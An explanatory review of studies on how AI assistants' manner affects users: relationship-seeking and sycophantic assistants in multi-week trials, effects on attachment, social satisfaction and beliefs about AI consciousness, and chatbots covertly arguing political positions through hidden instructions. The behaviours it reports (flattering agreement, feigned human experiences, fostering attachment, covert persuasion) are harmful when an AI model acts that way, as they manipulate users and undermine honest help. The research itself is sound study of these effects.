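To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies written by language models, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. If a user mentions passing a driving test, the first might be "I've been grinning since you told me!" and the second "Congratulations. You can now drive on your own." The researchers adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. They then applied v to Llama 3.1 70B at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

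A prompt can give a model a similar personality, but users can easily get the model to change it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered Llama changed as easily as the prompted models, so the main analysis leaves out zero and compares the two positive steering strengths with the two negative ones. Its results therefore show how friendly assistants differ from cold ones, but not how either differs from an ordinary assistant.

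The vector also affected sycophancy, which rose steadily with λ, from 36.9 per cent at −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. Most scores for knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed close to normal between −1 and 1. The trial did not go as far as ±1.5, but its friendlier assistants probably still agreed with people more, much as the Oxford team's warm models did, and some of the effects below may come from that agreement rather than from friendliness.

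### Design and main results

The 2,028 people who signed up matched the British adult population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either personal and emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

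| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The assistant is engaging | +7.4 |
| It is likeable | +5.4 |
| It is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| It understands me | +10.3 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
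| AI is conscious | +4.9 |

People found the friendly assistants more pleasant but no more useful. Helpfulness ratings for the two kinds of assistant stayed about equally close throughout the month, so participants seem to have separated how much they enjoyed a conversation from how much it helped them.

Users rated the assistant most engaging and likeable when its relationship-seeking was moderate, at a strength of about 0.5. Ratings were lower at 1, the strongest setting, and the measures of attachment followed a similar curve. Incoherent replies do not explain the drop, because in a preliminary study with 297 people the stronger setting made the assistant only slightly less coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may find the assistant false when it claims human experiences, such as remembering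 its own driving test.

Before the trial, the researchers classed participants in both groups by their attitudes, with 56 per cent as enthusiasts for human-like AI and 44 per cent as sceptics. If enthusiasts like a lot of relationship-seeking and sceptics only a little, a moderate assistant could get the best average without being many people's favourite.

### Liking less and wanting more

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Over 19 sessions, these changes narrowed the gap by nearly 7 points, and slightly more than half of that came from the rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding assistants.

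This is the best evidence so far that novelty partly explains why people enjoy a distinctive manner. The arena votes could not show whether that enjoyment would fade, and in this study some of it did. But the friendly assistants' own ratings fell by only about three points out of 100, so people still liked them almost as much as at the start.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster among people with a relationship-seeking assistant. Participants' feeling that the assistant understood them declined in all groups, and declined faster among those with a relationship-seeking assistant.

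Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a person can keep reaching for crisps after they have stopped tasting good. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking assistants begin to separate liking from wanting in a similar way. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen sums up the result as "liking decreases while wanting increases".

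That summary is accurate but makes a mild effect sound dramatic. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were finishing the whole study rather than just a week's conversations. They were about to lose some paid work and a routine that 93 per cent of them said they had enjoyed, and a single question about sadness cannot separate these losses from the loss of the assistant. But these other losses do not explain why sadness rose faster with the friendly assistants, since the study ended in the same way for everyone.

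Participants' plans are further evidence of wanting. After four weeks, people with a relationship-seeking assistant rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session group, the assistant's manner made no clear difference to these plans a month later. Gausen also describes the attachment as self-reinforcing. The evidence is that people who felt sadder about parting also expressed more interest in AI companions. But this would also happen if some people are more inclined to both.

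### Saying goodbye

The researchers also wanted to measure attachment without relying on ratings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the assistant and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye took extra time to do so for no extra money.

Forty-four per cent said goodbye. People who had talked to an assistant only once were given the same choice at the end of their session, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28 per cent. Some of the farewells were therefore probably just politeness.

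The gap between 28 and 44 per cent fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study. Although both groups came from the same pool, people who complete 20 sessions may be more conscientious than people who complete one, and so more inclined to end the conversation politely.

Participants most often said goodbye to a moderately relationship-seeking assistant, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest one, so the friendly and cold groups did not differ clearly on average. The farewells may still have felt different, since 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest assistant felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other four strengths.

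### One in 23

Group averages could hide that some people liked the assistant less while others wanted it more. The researchers therefore fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for how much they liked the assistant and one for how sad they felt when the week ended. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
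| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23 per cent who wanted the assistant more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. This pattern was more common with relationship-seeking assistants, and the difference amounted to one extra case for every 23 people. The calculation is

people per extra case = 1 / (share with friendly assistant − share with cold assistant)

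One extra case in 23 people is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, it implies shares of roughly 25 and 21 per cent. The pattern therefore appeared in nearly one person in four, with the friendly manner accounting for an increase of one person in 23. The difference grew to one in 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a friendly assistant with people who debated policy with a cold one.

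The classification uses only the direction of each line, so someone whose liking fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone who found the assistant boring but was miserable without it. Liking also fell on average for the friendly assistants and rose for the cold ones, so more people in the friendly group would be in the bottom row of the table even if the assistant's manner had no effect on wanting. The test was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, which is reasonable for a prediction made in advance but not overwhelming.

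"Dependency" is also a strong word for this pattern. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots that criticises researchers for using such terms loosely. For the reviewers, problematic use involves losing control of a habit, neglecting other priorities for it or continuing despite real harm. Psychological attachment involves more than sadness at parting. It includes, for example, turning to somebody for safety when distressed. The two trend lines measure none of this, though they might help researchers find people to watch more closely.

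### Mood and wellbeing

Relationship-seeking assistants improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, and this advantage shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking assistants had no measurable effect on longer-term wellbeing. Two scores, for emotional and social health, combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The difference between the relationship-seeking and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a margin of 0.05 either way, and 0.04 in social health, which was not significant.

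The trial was large enough that any average effect is probably very small. But everyone in it talked to an AI, so it tested the effect of the assistant's manner, not the effect of using an assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested the effect of use by having 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It also found no overall effect on social health or loneliness, though a trial of that size could miss a modest one.

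In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the assistant's manner. People who discussed personal and emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The first group did about as well as the single-session group, and the policy debaters did slightly better. The researchers suggest that talking to an AI about one's troubles for a month does no direct harm but takes the place of something more beneficial. This interpretation relies on the same non-random comparison between the two studies as the goodbye rates, and it is unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

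### Friend, tool and conscious being

Participants generally saw the assistant as more of a tool than a friend, but a relationship-seeking manner moved their ratings 14.5 points towards friend, one of the largest effects in the trial. This impression formed within the first week and then remained stable.

The friendly assistants also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious. Their average answer to five questions about whether AI really is conscious, including whether it has emotions and whether it feels pain or upset when insulted, rose by 4.9 points, though most people still did not think it was. Some participants may have believed the friendly assistants, which simulated emotions and claimed to have lived through things.

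After a single session, the effect on beliefs was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change people's views of AI as a whole. However, the single-session group answered these questions a month after their only conversation, while the others answered on the last day of a month of conversations. One session might change people's beliefs briefly, with the effect fading before it was measured.

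Friendliness also made assistants seem to remember people. Participants rated assistants with access to earlier conversations 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33.0 for assistants that started afresh each day. Among the assistants without memory, relationship-seeking ones scored 13.2 points higher than others. Real memory made no clear difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the assistant.

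This supports the idea that people enjoy a distinctive answer partly because they feel noticed. It also shows that an assistant can make people feel this way without having any record of them, for example by warmly asking how their week has been going. Users' reports that an assistant "understands" them are therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything about them.

### What single-session ratings reward

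Developers usually collect preference data from single conversations, when a friendly assistant has its largest advantage. Kirk and colleagues argue that these ratings overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run, and that training on them may help explain why current models are sociable and sycophantic.

Collecting ratings later would help less than one might expect, because the friendly assistants were still ahead after 20 sessions and training can amplify a small lead. Suppose, for illustration, that users choose a friendly reply over a cold one 60 per cent of the time in their first session and 54 per cent of the time in their twentieth. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 10, the formula given earlier predicts that the friendly reply would appear 98 per cent of the time after training on the first-session choices, and still 83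 per cent of the time after training on the later ones.

Return visits could be an even worse guide. If wanting rises while liking falls, a developer who rewards return visits favours wanting at the expense of liking. Helpfulness ratings look more promising because the friendly manner did not raise them, but flattery can, as Sharma and colleagues' analysis of crowdworkers' choices showed.

The researchers used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28. Appeal and attachment were both highest at a λ of 0.5, so developers who followed users' ratings would have had reason to make their models friendlier still. Since 2025, some models have become less relationship-seeking, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done.

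### Text and voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial

An earlier four-week trial points to different effects of an expressive manner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They published the results a month before the flattering update of April 2025.

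The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or topics of their choice. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

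People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But at average levels of use, they became less dependent on either voice than on text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral one. Both voice groups were also very slightly less lonely than the text group. These advantages faded among heavier users, and people who used the neutral voice a lot had less contact with other people and more problematic use than comparable text users.

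This seems to contradict the finding that relationship-seeking increases attachment, but the text condition used ordinary ChatGPT, whose wording may have been the warmest of the three. An automated classifier judged 47 per cent of its messages to be empathetic, against 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because they could type without being overheard. The voice conditions changed sound, wording and privacy at once, whereas the steering vector changed only the text of the replies.

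Across all conditions, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the study lonelier and more dependent on it. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.10 more points of dependence and 0.03 more points of loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month might have chatted more because of it.

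The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the small average declines in loneliness and in contact with other people. The time of year could have caused them instead. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or sent very few messages, presumably the people who had tired of the chatbot.

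### Paid conversations and everyday use

Kirk and colleagues lost far fewer participants, partly because they paid £12 an hour with bonuses for completed weeks. The payments also make it impossible to tell who would have come back without them. The study may have exaggerated the decline in liking, because people who would have quit after three days had to keep talking. It may also have hidden stronger attachment, because a lonely person who might have talked late into the night had only five to ten minutes on weekdays.

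Studies of unpaid use do not clearly show a growing habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports on a 21-day trial with the same design and number of participants as Guingrich and Graziano's. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, when a quarter of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The study also links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing, but it is observational, and nearly two thirds of the original users did not take the second survey.

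Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it by choice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Like Kirk and colleagues, the researchers found no change in broader wellbeing. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may have little to do with how it talks to users.

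The steered assistant was also well behind current products. The method requires access to a model's activations, which companies do not usually give outsiders, so Kirk and colleagues used an open model from 2024. A newer assistant with better jokes might take longer to become dull, or people might grow more attached to it. OpenAI could run a test closer to ordinary life using the warmth controls it added to ChatGPT. It could randomly assign willing users a warmer or cooler setting for a few months, without paying them, and record how they rate the conversations and how often they come back.

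## Three weeks of personal advice from a sycophantic assistant

The steering vector that made assistants friendlier also made them more sycophantic, so the four-week trial could not separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, published in May 2026, reports five experiments, four of which compared a sycophantic assistant with others given the same instructions on tone. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the Oxford study of warm models, ran the experiments with colleagues at Oxford and Stanford. All five experiments concerned personal advice, and they had 3,075 participants in total. The researchers asked about friends and family as well as AI.

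### Changing agreement but not tone

All the assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had instructions to agree with users' views and support them. The neutral one had no instruction to take a side, and a second step removed validating language from its replies. The researchers added this step because the model tends to side with users even without being asked. The challenging assistant, used only in the last two experiments, had the neutral prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

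Suppose a user wants to skip a friend's wedding because they are tired. The sycophantic assistant might say that the user has earned a quiet weekend and that a real friend will understand. The neutral one might say that the trip would be tiring and that staying away could hurt the friend. The challenging one might ask how the user would have felt if the friend had skipped theirs. All three could use the same relaxed, friendly tone.

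With a neutral condition, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked, criticism cannot explain a difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

Warmth is harder to rule out. The instructions on tone were identical, but removing validation may also have removed some kindness, since "That sounds exhausting" both validates a feeling and sounds caring. Participants did feel more cared for by the sycophantic assistant. The experiments therefore separate agreement from a chatty or formal style fairly well, but not from everything people experience as warmth.

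### The support people want and the support they got

In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice and rated how important it would be to receive four kinds of support. Some rated support from a close friend, relative or partner, and the others rated support from an AI chatbot. In the second experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rated how much of each kind of support it gave them.

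| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Received more from the sycophantic assistant than from the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (no clear difference) | 0.07 (no clear difference) |

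The sycophantic assistant was therefore better than the neutral one at giving the kinds of support that people mainly want from each other, but no better at giving practical advice. Nobody in the second experiment talked to a friend, so we can't tell whether the assistant gave as much emotional support as a friend would.

In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask about their situation, discussed it with one of the two assistants, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative than when the person was a romantic partner.

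An effect of 0.18 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55 per cent of the time. The ratings are also predictions, and the conversation with the friend might have gone well. The study had no group without an assistant, so the difference could also come from the neutral chat making the conversation seem easier, for instance by helping people see how their friend might respond.

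### The three-week trial

The fourth experiment tested whether such effects last. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,400 American adults that matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were asked to have four conversations a week, of at least seven turns each, for three weeks, and about 84 per cent of them completed all twelve.

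Participants chose from 16 topics. Most were tempting but questionable plans or habits, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics like these because uncritical approval of them could do real harm. The trial therefore probably shows a larger effect than the same assistant would have on someone who mostly asks for recipes.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (d) |
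|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (no clear difference) |
| Intellectual humility (awareness that one may be wrong) | 0.01 (no clear difference) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 (no clear difference) |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 (no clear difference) |
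| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (no clear difference) |

Before the trial, the researchers named four primary outcomes: preference for AI advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, and an inflated view of oneself. Only the preference for AI advice clearly changed. People still tended to prefer advice from friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one.

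According to the paper's abstract, users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the assistant as from those close to them. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and stayed much the same for three weeks, although the word "became" suggests a gradual shift.

Participants did feel more understood by the assistant over time, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group, even though the assistant forgot each conversation before the next. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the same feeling declined, most quickly with friendly assistants. Agreement may keep people feeling understood for longer than friendliness does. But these participants always discussed personal matters, while many of Kirk's debated policy, and the two teams used different models. People also found the sycophantic assistant more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to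 follow its advice. That advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other two assistants.

In the single-conversation experiments, people were more certain they had been right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a critical one. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were also more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not clearly more certain than those with the neutral one. Much of the difference in those earlier experiments may therefore have come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

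### Satisfaction with other people

Average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the assistant seems to have affected how people felt about their social lives without making them withdraw.

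One possible reason is that the assistant turned people against whoever they had complained about. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* quotes some users who fear that constant validation encourages people to cut off relationships. Ibrahim's team tested part of this idea in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who used a sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The experiment therefore doesn't support the simplest version of the explanation, though twelve conversations might have a different effect.

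The researchers favour a different explanation, based on comparison. They calculated how much more understood each person felt by other people than by the assistant. The gap averaged 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Talking to a sister who needs the whole story explained twice may seem less satisfying when an assistant appears to understand at once.

To test this, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

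indirect effect = (effect of the assistant on the gap) × (association between the gap and satisfaction)

The sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap by 0.43 points. The published indirect effect of −0.079 implies that, among people with the same assistant, satisfaction was about 0.18 points lower when the gap was one point narrower. The indirect effect is 41 per cent of the total difference of 0.19 points. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but it was more than half of the total, so the comparison with the assistant does not account for the whole difference even if the analysis is right.

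The analysis also can't prove that the narrower gap lowered satisfaction. The study assigned people to assistants at random, but it couldn't randomize how understood they felt. Someone who fell out with a friend that week would feel less understood by people and less satisfied with their social life, whatever the assistant said.

Using a gap makes this problem worse because it combines feeling understood by AI with feeling understood by other people. The assistant mainly changed how understood people felt by AI, and had no clear effect on how understood they felt by other people. But satisfaction with one's social life may depend mostly on feeling understood by other people. If so, the two terms being multiplied reflect different feelings, and the formula can produce an indirect effect even if feeling understood by an assistant doesn't change how anyone sees their friends. Consistent with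 this concern, the researchers found that feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the drop in satisfaction. The drop could still be real but have another cause.

In a similar analysis of the preference for AI advice, feeling understood accounted for 59 per cent of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent and good mood for 34 per cent. The percentages add up to 141 because the explanations overlap. A person who feels understood is likely to call the conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood, so the percentages don't show which of these mattered most.

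An experiment could test the comparison directly by adding an assistant whose replies show that it has understood the user but do not take their side, like the receptive replies Isley and colleagues produced. If satisfaction fell just as much with that assistant, the cause would be users feeling understood, and removing sycophancy would not solve the problem.

### How much weight the satisfaction result can bear

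Half of the paper's title is about satisfaction, but satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The researchers listed it before collecting data, so they could not have added it afterwards to fit the results, but it was not one of their main predictions. They corrected its p-value, to 0.022, for comparing the sycophantic assistant with more than one alternative, but not for all the other outcomes they measured. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one gives a p-value that low is about 20 per cent.

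With roughly 340 people in each group, the estimate of 0.20 is also imprecise. It is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.05, which hardly anyone would notice, to 0.35.

The published results compare the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, so it is unclear which of the two changed people. Talking through a dilemma with an impartial assistant might help someone get on better with their family, so the neutral group's satisfaction could have risen while the sycophantic group's stayed the same. The group without an assistant completed surveys only at the beginning and end, so its results can't be used to check this week by week.

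Lower satisfaction is not always a loss either. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice. Some participants valued an affirming chatbot because they had no comparable support from people. One transgender participant described the search for affirmation elsewhere as "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Someone in that position may be right to expect more from those around them. Other participants distrusted the same behaviour, and one called chatbots "too pro-me". In Ibrahim's trial, the effects on the primary outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social networks.

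### Choosing between three assistants

In the fifth experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of the three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. They then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference.

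People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that it was the easiest to talk to. All three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. Users can apparently recognise that an assistant is objective and still prefer to talk to a different one.

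This seems to conflict with *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. People who consulted an extra-sycophantic chatbot found it less useful and less enjoyable than those who consulted an ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker.

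Different starting points explain most of the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already favoured the user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do, and the extra-sycophantic version raised that to 59 points. Ibrahim's neutral assistant, by contrast, had the usual validation removed. Naveed and Fain likewise found that people disliked an assistant less validating than the default but gained nothing from a more validating one. People seem to want some affirmation, and current assistants may already supply about as much as they want. Ibrahim's choice experiment could not test this because it did not include an ordinary assistant. People may also want more sympathy when discussing a divorce than when choosing investments.

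The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of styles will probably not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Their experiment supports this for choices made straight after a pleasant conversation. It is weaker evidence about a settings menu, where people choose a named style in advance, but naming the style might not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, explicit warnings made people slightly less keen to return to a sycophantic chatbot (d = −0.15 for the plainer warning), but did not make them feel less understood by it.

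### From three weeks to several years

The paper describes it as an open question whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. A constant rate of decline is implausible, because if satisfaction with friends fell by another 0.19 points every three weeks, it would drop by more than three points in a year. The difference in preference for AI advice held steady, which suggests an early shift that then levels off. But the sense of being understood kept growing, so a slower change is also possible.

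The trial also found no difference in users' emotional wellbeing between the assistants. The paper argues that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects last, but the number of users doesn't determine whether they do.

*Living with AI Companions* followed users of Character.AI for about a year, much longer than any of the trials. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the end spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also did not vary how sycophantic the chatbots were, and role-play with a fictional character differs from asking for personal advice.

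Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks. Their experiment provides better evidence of cause, but it tested AI use in general. Participants saw people in person more often than the comparison group did, by 0.18 standard deviations. Their satisfaction with their social interactions rose by 0.14, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an assistant. An assistant could replace conversations like these even if it were completely frank.

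Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, which could mean that the social harm from AI builds up over the years. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the time people spent on AI each day made no difference.

None of these is an independent check on the three-week trial, because the Stanford researcher Diyi Yang worked on all three studies. A separate team could repeat the trial with satisfaction as a primary outcome, add a group that uses an ordinary assistant, give the group without an assistant the same weekly surveys, and contact everyone again after a year. It could also ask participants' friends whether they had noticed any change.

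## Whether assistants shift political opinions

An assistant that favours a political view may move its users towards it, while a sycophantic one may strengthen the views they already hold. Suppose that half of an assistant's users rate their support for a new tax at 40 out of 100, and the other half rate it at 60. An assistant that favours the tax might move them to 43 and 63, raising the average from 50 to 53. A sycophantic assistant might move them to 37 and 63. The average would stay at 50, so a poll that tracked only the average would not detect that the gap between the two halves had grown from 20 points to 26.

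### Eight weeks of covert arguing

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler chatbot could change people's minds. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

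The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their initial view of the policy. It could do so only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. A supporter who asked for help with a household budget might read that some people propose monthly payments for everyone, but the cost would be hard to cover.

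The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

| Movement towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert arguing | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
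| In a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect barely reached statistical significance, and the one-point change in the vote could be anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the policy mentioned.

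But the arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, the average effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

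The comparison also favours the open conversation because people gave their opinions straight after it, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. A pilot on the same platform shows that such effects can fade. The researchers paid two groups to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly told one group that social media is good for mental health and gave the other a balanced account. The groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations at the time, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks.

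Velez and colleagues planned to survey everyone again four weeks after the main trial, but cancelled the follow-up because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

Participants in the covert group used the chatbot as much as the others did, but they found it slightly more biased and were slightly less keen to keep using it, by 0.12 and 0.11 standard deviations respectively. The researchers argue that a company that pushed harder would risk driving users away. They also had a reward model score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same 437 messages, and the covert reply scored higher 67 per cent of the time. Training an assistant for users' approval would therefore probably discourage it from lecturing them.

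Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In everyday use, though, people seldom argue about politics with an assistant.

### Writing with an opinionated model

An assistant that helps people write has more opportunity to influence them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Whenever a writer paused, the model suggested how to continue.

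People whose assistant was slanted for or against social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence, although they wrote most of their sentences without its help. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10 per cent of people noticed an imbalance when the model's slant matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent when it did not.

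A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same shift in opinion in two experiments with 2,582 people. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text, so some of the effect probably comes from putting the argument into one's own words. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

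Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received a strong warning of this kind rated a chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. People may find it harder to disown a sentence they have just accepted into their own post than to argue with a chatbot they distrust.

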